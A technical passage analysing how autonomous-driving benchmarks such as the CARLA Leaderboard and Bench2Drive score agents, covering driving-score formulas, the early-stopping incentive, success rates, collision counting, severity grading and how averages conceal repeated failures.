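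### The normalised driving score

To remove the incentive, Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which uses the number of infractions per kilometre instead of the total:

$$\widehat{DS}(x) = 100\,x\,I$$

At a steady infraction rate, $I$ doesn't change with distance, so the score grows in proportion to $x$ and is highest at the end of the route. The agent that runs one stop sign per kilometre would now score 80 for a full route, up from 10.7.

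Correcting for early stopping raises all scores, so the paper multiplies every factor by 0.2 in its own tests to keep the results in the familiar range. A pedestrian collision then has a factor of 0.10, a vehicle collision 0.12 and running a stop sign 0.16. The paper does not discuss that this scaling also makes the penalties for serious and minor infractions more alike. With the original factors, hitting one pedestrian reduces the score about as much as running three stop signs. With the scaled factors, it reduces the score only about as much as running 1.3 stop signs.

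On the validation routes, TransFuser++ has a normalised score of 4.94 when it drives on. When it stops early, multiplying its average completion by its average $I$ gives only about 2, so stopping early no longer gives it an advantage. The privileged expert PDM-Lite scores 61.55. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalised score for these long routes and the ordinary driving score for shorter ones. Its agent, a learned planner, scored 28.6, less than half the expert's score, even though it reads the exact positions of objects directly from the simulator.

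### The 2025 formula

CARLA instead changed its infraction score in version 2.1. In the notice for that version, it explained that participants had worked out "the best possible moment to stop", which went against the purpose of the competition. CARLA says the score changed from exponential to linear, but the new penalty is actually the reciprocal of a linear sum.

If an agent collects coefficients at a steady rate of $c$ per kilometre, its score is

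$$S(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + cLx}, \qquad S'(x) = \frac{100}{(1+cLx)^2}.$$

The derivative is always positive, so driving further always raises the score. An agent that runs one stop sign per kilometre has $c = 0.25$. On a 10-kilometre route, it scores 21.2 points if it stops after 45 percent of the route and 28.6 if it finishes. Each additional kilometre adds less to the score, from 8 points for the first to 0.9 for the last.

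This result depends on the steady rate. If an agent has driven 90 percent of a route cleanly and is certain to run a red light in the remainder, it scores 90 points by parking and 71.4 by finishing. Finishing raises the score only if the distance grows by a larger percentage than the denominator. An agent that could recognise situations it tends to fail would therefore still gain by refusing to enter them late in a route. This is harder to exploit than a fixed stopping distance because the agent has to recognise those situations in advance.

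### The falling price of repeats

An agent loses the most points for its first infraction on a route and fewer for each one after that. The table shows how running successive red lights lowers the score of an agent that finishes the route and commits no other infractions.

| Red light | Cost in 2.0 | Score left in 2.0 | Cost in 2.1 | Score left in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0 | 70.0 | 28.6 | 71.4 |
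| 2nd | 21.0 | 49.0 | 15.9 | 55.6 |
| 3rd | 14.7 | 34.3 | 10.1 | 45.5 |
| 4th | 10.3 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 38.5 |
| 5th | 7.2 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 33.3 |
| 10th | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 20.0 |

Under the older formula, each red light an agent runs removes 30 percent of the remaining score. Under the 2.1 formula, that percentage falls with each violation, from 28.6 for the first to 22.2 for the second and 18.2 for the third. An agent that runs ten red lights on one route keeps 20 points under the 2.1 formula and fewer than 3 under the older one. The change that removed the reward for stopping therefore also reduced the penalty for breaking the same rule repeatedly.

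An infraction also removes fewer points if the agent has already committed infractions of other types. Hitting a pedestrian lowers the score by 50 points on an otherwise clean route. If the agent has already run three red lights, the same collision lowers it by 17.2 points in the older version and 14.2 in the newer one. The loss also depends on route completion, because an agent that hits a pedestrian and completes no more than 20 percent of the route has at most 20 points before penalties.

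A route score therefore doesn't identify which infractions occurred. In the older version, an agent that runs two red lights scores 49, one point less than an agent that hits a pedestrian. Each Bench2Drive route has one main hazard, so repeated infractions within a route are less common, and averaging across routes matters more.

### Slow driving inside and outside the score

The first version of the Leaderboard had no penalty for low speed. According to *SimLingo*, most agents drove very slowly as a result, which makes it much easier to react to other road users. Gerstenecker and colleagues add that pedestrians became irrelevant at those speeds. Version 2.0 added a penalty that compares the agent's speed with that of nearby traffic each time the agent completes a quarter of the route. The factor for each check can fall as low as 0.70, so an agent that drives very slowly but commits no other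 infraction could score 24 points (100 × 0.70⁴). In version 2.1, the same agent would score 38.5.

Bench2Drive usually leaves the speed check out of the driving score and reports a separate measure called efficiency. At 20 evenly spaced checkpoints along the route, the harness calculates the agent's speed as a percentage of the speed of surrounding traffic, and it averages these percentages (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*). A value above 100 means the agent drove faster than the traffic around it.

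The choice changes the scores considerably. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025), which introduces a camera-based agent of that name, reports results under both protocols. The agent scores 65.89 with the speed penalty inside the driving score and 73.86 with speed reported apart. The second protocol also relaxes the time limit, so the difference of 8 points doesn't come from the speed penalty alone. The difference varied widely among the agents in the same comparison:

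| Agent | Speed penalty inside the score | Speed reported apart | Difference | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 2.93 | 157.94 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 7.97 | 197.76 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 8.09 | 129.21 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 21.31 | 70.22 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 22.56 | 69.33 |

The pattern holds for all nine agents that *Hydra-NeXt* lists. The four that drove faster than traffic gained 3 to 8 points from the switch, and the five slower ones gained 12 to 23. The switch also cut Hydra-NeXt's lead over DriveAdapter from 23 points to under 10 and reversed the order of VAD and UniAD.

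Both protocols are defensible. A car that drives at half the speed of traffic is a nuisance and can be a hazard, so a single score that ignores slow driving overrates cautious agents. But for evaluating safety, it helps to report slow driving separately from collisions, because an agent can get a driving score of 70 either by driving too slowly or by hitting other cars.

Papers don't always make clear which protocol they used. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists "Too Slow" among the Bench2Drive penalties, with a factor of 0.70, but doesn't list stop signs. Yet the score it reports for UniAD, 45.81, comes from the protocol without the speed penalty. If the 66.77 reported for SafeDrive's own agent includes that penalty, it is too low for a fair comparison with the other scores.

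The same confusion affects explanations of the results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the scores of eight agents on Bench2Drive and on NAVSIM, the test based on real recordings. SafeDrive had the best collision record on NAVSIM but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving and timeouts, although they say their comparison uses the protocol that leaves slow driving out of the score. Across the eight agents, progress on NAVSIM predicted rank by driving score on Bench2Drive better than the NAVSIM collision record did (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45). This is weak evidence, because there were only eight agents and their collision scores all fell between 97.8 and 99.5, but it fits a formula in which distance is one of the two factors multiplied together.

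### Scores from different versions

CARLA advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1, even though the routes and scenarios are the same. No conversion factor exists, because the effect of the new formula depends on how an agent's infractions are spread over its routes. A single collision with a vehicle lowers the score slightly more in 2.1 than in 2.0, but several infractions on one route lower it less in total. The ranking of two agents can therefore reverse. For example, an agent that completes half of every route without infractions scores 50 in both versions, while one that finishes every route but runs two red lights on each scores 49 in 2.0 and 55.6 in 2.1.

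Researchers could recalculate old scores from the harness's files, which list every infraction on every route. But the comparison would still be unfair for agents that stopped early to score better under the old formula. Those agents would need new runs with the early stopping removed.

*Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), which describes a top entry in the Leaderboard 2.0 challenge, states that Leaderboard 2.0 scores cannot be compared with scores from the first Leaderboard because the new version added harder scenarios, such as opening car doors and emergency vehicles. Before comparing two driving scores, a reader needs to know the routes, the penalty formula, how slow driving was treated and whether either agent stopped on purpose.

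### Who chose the coefficients

The CARLA team chose the penalty coefficients, and the documentation gives severity as the only reason for them. It contains no crash data, survey or calculation to explain why a pedestrian collision should halve the score, or why running a red light should reduce it by 30 percent. The main factors go back to the first Leaderboard. *LangProp* (2024), a study in which a language model writes driving code, lists the same values for that version: 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. Version 2.1 seems to carry these values over, since its coefficients give almost the same penalty for a single infraction.

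The ranking by severity is sensible, but the relative sizes of the coefficients are hard to justify. In the crash statistics of Najm and colleagues, a pedestrian crash caused nearly six times the harm of an average single-vehicle crash. In version 2.1, the coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is less than twice that for hitting a static object, and only 2.5 times that for running a red light. Infractions that cause no harm in themselves, such as running a red light, are hard to place on this scale because a fair coefficient would depend on how often they lead to a crash.

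These weights can give a more dangerous driver a higher score. On Longest6 v2, Gerstenecker and colleagues report a driving score of 74.7 for PlanT 2.0 and 73 for PDM-Lite, the expert it learned from. But PlanT 2.0 had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.03, while PDM-Lite had no pedestrian collisions. The difference in score is small, and the expert's figures come from a separate study.

Other benchmarks penalize infractions differently. The original Longest6 benchmark sets the stop-sign factor to 1.0, so running a stop sign does not lower the score, and *LangProp* does the same. HiDrive adds legal and ethics factors. *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for several driving agents at once, departs furthest from CARLA's approach. A single at-fault collision or running one red light sets its driving score to zero. For lesser faults it subtracts fixed amounts from 100, such as 20 points for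 at least five seconds of speeding, 20 for a near miss with a pedestrian and 10 for a lane change without a signal.

The *VehicleArena* rules penalize the fifth lane change without a signal as much as the first, and they deduct points when a car passes too close to a pedestrian, even without contact. An agent that runs one red light gets a score of zero, so the score can't distinguish it from an agent that runs ten. When most agents still fail often, as on CARLA's long routes, giving zero for a single failure like this would leave nearly all of them with zero on nearly every route. CARLA's softer penalties can still rank weak agents, but they let an agent that has hit someone keep much of its score.

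## What success rate and collision counts record

Success rate is the share of routes that an agent finishes in time without an infraction. An agent that hits a pedestrian can keep half of its driving score for that route, but the route adds nothing to its success rate. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so each one accounts for 0.45 percentage points of the success rate.

### Which events fail a route

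Jia and colleagues count a route as successful if the car reaches its destination within the allotted time and commits no infraction on the way:

$$SR = \frac{n_\text{success}}{n_\text{total}}$$

Bench2Drive's scoring script first checks that the agent completed the route. It then fails the route if the list of infractions has any entry other than slow driving.

| Fails the route | Does not fail the route |
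|---|---|
| Any counted collision | Driving more slowly than traffic |
| Running a red light or stop sign | Harsh braking or swerving |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | Passing someone too closely |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | Speeding |
| Driving outside the permitted lanes | |
| Straying over 30 metres, standing idle for 180 seconds, or running out of time | |

The infraction table in the Bench2Drive paper is misleading here, because it includes slow driving and omits stop signs.

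Success rate also depends on the time limit. Under the current protocol, which allows more time, the larger UniAD's success rate rises from 9.5 to 16.4 percent, and DriveAdapter's rises from 30.7 to 33.1 percent.

Some agents drive to places where CARLA itself crashes before it can score the route. Jia and colleagues give those routes a score of zero. Leaving out routes without a result can noticeably raise the average. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares four agents on the 211 of its 228 work-zone routes that had results for all four. The best agent had a driving score of 64.4, which would have been 59.6 if the other 17 routes had counted as zero.

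Bench2Drive scores comfort separately. The software divides each drive into segments of 20 frames and checks whether acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits taken from human driving. A segment counts as uncomfortable if the agent brakes harder than 4.05 m/s², even when it is braking for a child. An agent that is stuck and standing still counts as smooth. Jia and colleagues reported that DriveAdapter had the highest success rate and the lowest comfort score, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found errors in the comfort software that invalidate such scores.

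### What a pass or fail leaves out

Success rate treats all failures alike. The table shows Bench2Drive results for an agent that finishes the route in each case.

| What happened on the route | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent brushed a traffic cone | 65 | No |
| The agent hit a pedestrian | 50 | No |
| The agent ran one red light | 70 | No |
| The agent ran five red lights | 16.8 | No |
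| The agent passed a pedestrian at 50 km/h with 10 centimetres to spare | 100 | Yes |

Driving score and success rate are more informative together. When slow driving is left out of the driving score, every successful route scores 100, so the average score on the failed routes is

$$\bar S_\text{fail} = \frac{DS - SR}{1 - SR/100},$$

with both measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the driving agent SimLingo a small network that decides when the agent should put its reasoning into words. Success rate rose from 67.3 to 76.2 percent, and driving score from 85.1 to 90.6. By the formula above, the average driving score on failed routes rose from 54 to 60. Many mixtures of failures would give an average of 60, which is also the score for finishing a route after hitting one vehicle.

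Success rate and driving score can also rank agents differently. In the comparison by Ling and colleagues, CriticVLA succeeds on more routes than BevAD (73.3 versus 72.7 percent) but has a lower driving score (88.0 versus 88.1).

### The five ability scores

Jia and colleagues also report success rates for five driving skills. They calculate each rate over the routes whose scenario types they assigned to that skill.

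| Skill | Scenario types | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 16 | 80 | Leaving a parking bay, turning left across traffic, exiting a motorway |
| Overtaking | 9 | 45 | Getting around roadworks, an accident or an opening car door |
| Emergency braking | 12 | 60 | A pedestrian stepping out, a car ahead braking hard, another driver running a red light |
| Giving way | 2 | 10 | An ambulance behind, an oncoming car cutting into the lane |
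| Traffic signs | 18 | 90 | Junctions with traffic lights or stop signs |

The numbers of types add up to 57, although the benchmark has 44 types, because 13 of the traffic-sign types also count towards merging or emergency braking. The paper lists 90 traffic-sign routes, but published scores are consistent with 95. For example, TransFuser++'s 82.11 percent is 78 out of 95, so the scoring script probably includes one more type.

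An agent can get a low ability score without lacking the skill the score is named after. Scenarios where pedestrians cross against the signal count toward both the traffic-sign and emergency-braking scores, so an agent that hits them loses points in both, even if it obeys every sign. An agent that brakes correctly for a cyclist and then scrapes a kerbside post also fails an emergency-braking route.

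Papers often average the five skill scores with equal weight, so one giving-way route changes the average by 2 points and one merging route changes it by 0.25. BLUE succeeds on more of the 220 routes than BevAD, yet BevAD has the higher average, 74.7 against 73.9. BevAD's lead comes from giving way, where it scores 76.7 and BLUE scores 50, a difference of fewer than three routes. Across the other four skills, BLUE averages 79.9 and BevAD 74.2.

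Half of the 16 agents in that comparison have a giving-way score of exactly 50, and BLUE scored 50 in all three of its runs. An agent that passes all five routes of one type and fails all five of the other would score 50. This plausibly explains BLUE's scores, because BLUE has only a front camera and can't see an ambulance behind it. But an agent that fails half the time in both situations would also score 50. Only separate results for each scenario type can distinguish an agent that sometimes fails from one that always fails in the same situation.

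### How CARLA counts collisions

A crash lasts for several simulation steps, so the harness has to decide how many collisions it amounts to. ScenarioRunner, the CARLA software that stages scenarios and checks for infractions, does this as follows:

1. A virtual sensor on the agent's car reports every contact that the physics engine detects, along with the object involved and the impulse, a measure of how hard the two met.
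2. The software ignores the contact if the car hit the same vehicle, pedestrian or movable object within the last five seconds.
3. It also ignores the contact if the car is still within five metres of its last counted collision, whatever it has now hit.
4. It ignores the contact if the agent's car is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second.
5. Otherwise, it adds one collision and records whether the car hit a vehicle, a pedestrian or a static object.

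These rules prevent one crash from counting dozens of times, but they can also leave out separate collisions. A car that drives into three pedestrians standing close together may add only one pedestrian collision to the count. If a car clips a cone and then hits a pedestrian three metres further on, the record shows only the collision with the cone.

One long scrape can count as several collisions. A car that scrapes along 20 metres of guardrail is counted as having about four, one for every five metres. Bench2Drive penalises each one, so the agent keeps 18 points for the route, whereas it would keep 50 after hitting a pedestrian.

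Only the speed check takes fault into account. A collision counts against the agent if another car hits it from behind while it is moving at walking pace, but not if it has stopped in the middle of a junction when another car hits it. NAVSIM goes further and counts only collisions that are the agent's fault under its rules. Assigning fault makes the count fairer, but the count can then miss an agent that repeatedly gets into crashes a more defensive driver would avoid.

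### Collisions per route and per kilometre

Agents that stop early meet fewer hazards, so they tend to have fewer collisions. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten routes, each 10 kilometres long with 20 evenly spaced hazards. Agent A finishes every route, and agent B gets stuck after 2 kilometres each time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 100 km | 20 km |
| Hazards met | 200 | 40 |
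| Collisions | 20 | 6 |
| Collisions per route | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Collisions per hazard met | 10% | 15% |

Agent B looks more than three times as safe per route, although it is more likely to crash at any given hazard. Counting collisions per kilometre, as the CARLA Leaderboard does, corrects the ranking here because the hazards are evenly spaced.

If hazards are not spread evenly along the route, collisions per kilometre can mislead too. Suppose the first 2 kilometres of each route contain only one hazard, and agent B crashes at three of the ten it meets. It now has 0.15 collisions per kilometre, fewer than agent A, but it crashes at 30 percent of the hazards it meets. Collisions per hazard met are the best guide to whether an agent can handle a situation, provided the report gives them separately for each type of hazard. To calculate them, researchers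 need to know which scenarios each agent reached and which collisions it had.

### Grading a crash by its severity

CARLA's collision sensor reports the impulse, but the standard driving score does not use it. An agent that bumps a pedestrian at 5 km/h gets the same penalty as one that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h. Braking late is usually much better than not braking at all, but it improves the driving score only if the car avoids contact.

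Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroNCAP*, give partial credit for slowing down. They took the idea from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and award up to five points:

$$NNS = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{v_i}{v_r}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the relative speed of the two vehicles at impact, and $v_r$ is what that speed would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that would have hit a stationary car at 50 km/h gets 1.2 points if it slows to 35 km/h, 3.6 if it slows to 5 km/h, and 5 if it avoids the car.

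The score measures how much the agent reduced the impact speed relative to a reference speed, so equally hard crashes can score differently. A collision at 20 km/h scores 2.4 points if the reference speed was 50 km/h but only 1.3 if it was 30 km/h. The score also falls linearly with impact speed, while crash energy grows with the square of the speed. Halving the impact speed therefore removes three quarters of the energy but scores only 2 points.

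Ljungbergh and colleagues define a collision as any overlap between the bounding boxes of the agent's car and the one vehicle that threatens it, so an agent that swerves around the vehicle into a wall would receive the full score. Very different behaviour can also produce the same average score. An agent that avoids half of the crashes and does nothing in the other half averages 2.5 points, the same as one that always crashes at 37.5 percent of the reference speed.

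A later benchmark also considers what the agent hit. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Gen-NCAP*, use the score

$$GNS = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ \dfrac{100}{1 + k\,s\,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is a weight for the kind of object, $s$ is the object's volume and $v$ is the speed of the agent's car at impact. Momentum inspired the formula, so hitting something large costs more than hitting something small. That is a poor fit for pedestrians. A box around a car has roughly 20 times the volume of a box around a person, so the weight for pedestrians must be more than 20 times the weight for cars before hitting a person costs more at the same speed.

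The formula also leaves out the speed of the other vehicle. If an agent stops and a lorry then hits it head-on, $v$ is zero and the score is 100. The NeuroNCAP score uses relative speed, so it would count this as a serious crash.

Despite these flaws, grading severity shows differences between agents that collision rates don't show. In the tests by Li and colleagues, DiffusionDrive crashed in 85.0 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the four agents tested, and VAD crashed in 85.3 percent. But DiffusionDrive's severity score was 27.5, while VAD's was 39.4.

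### Near misses

Even a severity score gives full marks to an agent that misses a pedestrian by a hand's breadth. Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car approaching something straight ahead, it is

$$TTC = \frac{d}{\Delta v},$$

where $d$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which it closes. Minimum distance is the smallest gap during the whole encounter.

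Suppose two agents approach a stationary car at 50 km/h on a dry road and brake at 8 m/s². One starts braking 25 metres away, with a time to collision of 1.8 seconds, and stops 12.9 metres short. The other starts at 12.5 metres, with 0.9 seconds left, and stops 0.4 metres short. Both pass the route with a driving score of 100. On a wet road, where they brake at only 5 m/s², the early braker still stops 5.7 metres short, but the late braker hits the car at 30 km/h. A benchmark that counts only collisions and stages the scenario only in dry weather would miss this failure.

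Time to collision and minimum distance detect different dangers. A car following 3 metres behind another at 100 km/h has no finite time to collision as long as both keep the same speed, but its minimum distance is dangerously small. The same is true of a car passing a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare, because the two are moving side by side and not towards each other. Minimum distance does not account for speed, so a car that passes close to a parked van at walking pace looks as dangerous as one that passes equally close at 50 km/h.

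Benchmark scenarios make time to collision harder to interpret because they force close encounters. If a pedestrian steps out 12.5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the time to collision starts at 0.9 seconds however well the agent drives. Comparing the agent with an expert on the same route helps separate the danger the designers staged from the danger the agent added, provided the expert has no more information than the agent.

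### The metrics compared

| Metric | Question it answers | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | How far did the agent get, after penalties? | Which infractions it committed |
| Success rate | On what share of routes did the agent finish without a counted infraction? | How serious or how frequent the infractions were on a failed route |
| Ability score | How often did the agent succeed on routes grouped under one skill? | One scenario type that the agent fails every time |
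| Collisions per route | How many collisions did the agent have on an average route? | Hazards it never reached because it stopped early |
| Collisions per kilometre | How many collisions did the agent have for the distance it drove? | Poor handling of hazards on a mostly quiet stretch |
| Collisions per hazard met | How likely was the agent to crash at a hazard? | Harm caused by each crash |
| NeuroNCAP score | How much did the agent reduce the impact speed? | A crash with anything other than the threatening vehicle |
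| Gen-NCAP score | How large was the object, of what kind, and how fast was the agent going? | A violent crash after the agent has stopped |
| Time to collision | How soon would the two have met without a change of course or speed? | Tailgating at a steady speed |
| Minimum distance | How close did the agent come? | The greater danger of a close pass at high speed |
| Efficiency | How fast did the agent drive compared with traffic? | A crash before the first speed check, 5 percent of the way along the route |
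| Comfort | How often did the drive stay within human limits for smoothness? | A gentle drive into an obstacle |

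## Why a high average can hide repeated violations

Bench2Drive's driving score is an average over 220 routes, so violations on a few of them hardly change it. Suppose that 15 of the routes have a stop sign (an illustrative number) and that an otherwise perfect agent runs every one. Each of those routes scores 80, which gives

$$DS = \frac{205 \times 100 + 15 \times 80}{220} = 98.6.$$

An agent that hits the pedestrian on all five routes of one scenario type, and makes no other mistake, has a driving score of 98.9 and a success rate of 97.7 percent. If it did not move at all on those five routes, its driving score would still be 97.7. Retraining an agent can change its score by more than the 1.1 points lost to the collisions. When Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 with three random seeds, its Bench2Drive scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

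### Partial credit on failed routes

As before, the average score on failed routes is $(DS - SR)/(1 - SR)$, where $DS$ is the driving score and $SR$ is the success rate, both as fractions. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran eight published agents on the 220 routes, and the last column below shows this average calculated from their results.

| Agent | Driving score | Success rate | Average score on failed routes |
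|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 96.59 | 91.19% | 61 |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 85.91% | 61 |
| SimLingo | 87.68 | 71.23% | 57 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 70.00% | 57 |
| CaRL | 81.82 | 57.27% | 57 |
| Orion | 75.33 | 51.14% | 50 |
| VAD | 46.18 | 17.89% | 34 |
| UniAD | 37.58 | 10.96% | 30 |

CaRL and PDM-Lite both read the simulator's true state. The UniAD and VAD figures come from runs with a corrected harness. TFv6 is the student agent that Nguyen and colleagues trained.

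The top five agents average 57 to 61 points on failed routes, but these averages don't establish how the agents typically fail. They may typically hit one vehicle and still finish the route, which scores 60. An equal mix of finished routes with one red-light violation (70 points) and routes that ended halfway (50 points) would also average 60.

*TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as where to drive, and breaks down its infractions. The agent has a driving score of 91.53 but fails 54 routes, which average 65 points. It reached the destination on only 24 of the 54, and only 13 involved a collision with a vehicle, so at most 13 of the failures can be completed routes with one collision. Even if the 24 finished routes had kept nearly all their points, the 30 unfinished ones would need to average about 38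 to bring the overall average to 65. This means that on a typical unfinished route, the agent covered a good part of the distance before the route ended.

A collision multiplies the driving score for the whole route by the same factor wherever it happens. A failure that ends the route lowers the score less the later it occurs, so an agent that gets stuck after 90 percent of the distance scores 90. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap between driving score and success rate to infractions near the end of short routes, which they say lower the score only slightly. Their explanation therefore applies to failures that end the route but not to collisions.

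Results from *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that supervises an existing driving agent while it drives, also suggest that failed routes receive generous partial credit. On one group of scenarios, it raised the success rate by 40 percentage points but the driving score by only 19.8 points. If scores on the other routes didn't change, the routes it turned from failures into successes had previously scored about 50.

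Agents with almost the same driving score can therefore fail very different numbers of routes. Four agents score between 91.5 and 92.4, but TrajWAM fails about 54 routes, a camera-only version of TFv6 about 45, PlanT 2.0 about 36 and the expert Think2Drive about 32. The contrast is sharper between the two experts that Nguyen and colleagues list. PDM-Lite scores 97.0 and fails about 17 routes, while the expert they modified for teaching scores 96.8 and fails only seven or eight. The scores are close because PDM-Lite's failed routes average 61 points and the modified expert's average about 6.

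### Different failures behind the same average

Bench2Drive's ability scores show where agents fail. The table combines published results from Fang and colleagues, *VECTOR-Drive* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026). The last paper's agent, ADT, outputs steering, throttle and brake directly. All columns after the first two are success rates in percent.

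| Agent | Driving score | Success rate | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajWAM | 91.5 | 75.5% | 75.0 | 82.2 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 77.4 |
| VECTOR-Drive | 88.9 | 71.8% | 57.5 | 78.3 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 82.6 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.3% | 53.8 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 50.0 | 82.1 |
| ADT | 77.9 | 55.0% | 50.0 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 50.0 | 57.9 |
| Orion | 77.7 | 54.6% | 25.0 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 30.0 | 69.2 |

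ADT and Orion are practically tied on both overall averages. But ADT fails 40 of the 80 merging routes, while Orion fails 60. On the 60 emergency-braking routes, ADT fails 23 and Orion fails 13. Neither average shows these differences, which would matter to someone choosing between the two for a road with many pedestrians.

VECTOR-Drive's failures are concentrated too, with 34 of 62 (55 percent) on merging routes, which make up 36 percent of the test. TrajWAM's failures are distributed differently, with 20 in merging, 8 in overtaking, 21 in emergency braking and 5 in giving way. Those four groups don't overlap and account for all 54 of its failed routes, so it must have passed all 25 routes outside these groups, which test only traffic signs. Those 25 routes contribute 11.4 points to its driving score however badly it merges or brakes.

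The average depends on the mix of routes because it weights each type of situation by its number of routes. Bench2Drive has five routes for each type, however often drivers encounter it. Its merging types total 80 routes and its emergency-braking types total 60. If those totals were swapped, VECTOR-Drive's success rate on the 140 routes would rise from 72 to 77 percent with no change in its driving.

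The same unevenness appears on *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that rebuilds real traffic in simulation. UniAD passed every red-light stopping test but only 39 to 65 percent of the tests in each of the other seven categories. VAD passed 22.7 percent of the red-light tests but came within four percentage points of UniAD in two other categories.

The score for each ability group is also an average over unlike situations. According to *AgentMoT* (2026), the traffic-sign group in the current version of Bench2Drive has 95 routes covering 19 scenario types. *Driving on Memory* therefore sorted the benchmark's 220 routes into narrower groups that don't overlap. Its agent without cameras did worse than the version with cameras in every group. Among the larger groups, the gaps were biggest for pedestrians and cyclists, cut-ins and sudden obstacles, and controlled junctions. *Bench2Drive-Plan*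 (2026), which tests planners that read the simulator's true state, reports the success rate for each of the 44 scenario types.

Results by type would also show what a giving-way score of 50 means. BLUE's missing rear camera could contribute to its score of 50, but missing cameras can't fully explain these scores. ADT has a rear camera and TrajWAM has a 360-degree view, yet both also score 50. In the comparison by Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, an agent called ETA scores 80 with only a front camera, so it passed at least three routes of each type.

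### Why an agent fails the same scenario every time

Most learned agents respond in much the same way whenever the scene looks the same, so a flaw in that response recurs. Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for such flaws in PlanT 2.0. It scores 92.4 on Bench2Drive, but many of its failures come from one kind of task, which is getting around roadworks, accidents and parked vehicles. They traced several repeated failures to the demonstrations, the inputs or the staging:

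- The expert passes obstacles with very little clearance. PlanT 2.0 copies this imperfectly and scrapes them, most often when it returns to its lane too early.
- The expert pulls out only when the oncoming lane is clear. PlanT 2.0 learned that a car already turned by 10 to 15 degrees may go, so once it has begun to pull out, it ignores oncoming traffic.
- In one scenario, oncoming cars drift over the centre line and the agent has to move right. On some rural roads there is a fence on that side. PlanT 2.0 receives no information about fences, so it hits them repeatedly.
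- In another, a parked car pulls out in front of the agent. PlanT 2.0 recognises the arrangement of parked cars and brakes early, which delays the trigger. It then accelerates when it is less than 6 metres away, because it never saw a late cut-in during training.

More demonstrations from the same expert would contain the same flaws. PlanT 2.0 reads object positions directly instead of using cameras, so the evidence for end-to-end agents is indirect. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect the findings to apply to end-to-end agents too, because most of the causes lie in the expert and the training data that such agents share.

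Better perception alone may not help much either. PLUTO, the best planner in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, is given the exact position of everything around it and still fails 64 percent of routes. Replacing that information with features computed from camera images lowered its driving score only from 64.7 to 61.4. At least for this planner, most failures seem to come from planning rather than perception.

### Progress, caution and rules without a penalty

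Because the driving score multiplies route completion by an infraction penalty, an agent can make up for extra infractions by driving further. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues compared ADT with a simpler version that always outputs a single action. On ten development routes, ADT raised the driving score from 75.0 to 82.9. Route completion rose from 84.1 to 93.1 percent, while the infraction penalty fell from 0.91 to 0.88, so ADT lost slightly more of its score to infractions. The difference in penalties is small given only ten routes and three seeds, and an agent that drives further also meets more hazards.

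Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. They gave TransFuser++ an estimate of collision risk as an extra input and tested it on CARLA's 20 validation routes in the Town13 map. One version of the estimate was noisy, and the other pinpointed the moment of danger.

| Version of TransFuser++ | Collisions per km | Route completion | Driving score (2.1 formula) |
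|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.647 | 39.3% | 4.442 |
| Fine-tuned with the noisy estimate | 1.871 | 36.2% | 4.440 |
| Fine-tuned with the precise estimate | 1.609 | 41.9% | 5.069 |
| Trained from scratch with the precise estimate | 1.583 | 46.4% | 4.881 |

With the noisy estimate, the agent collided 14 percent more often per kilometre, but its driving score stayed the same. The version trained from scratch had the lowest collision rate and got furthest, yet it came second on driving score because it committed more infractions of other kinds. A developer who picked the version with the best driving score would therefore have missed the one with the lowest collision rate, although the gap between the two lowest rates is small.

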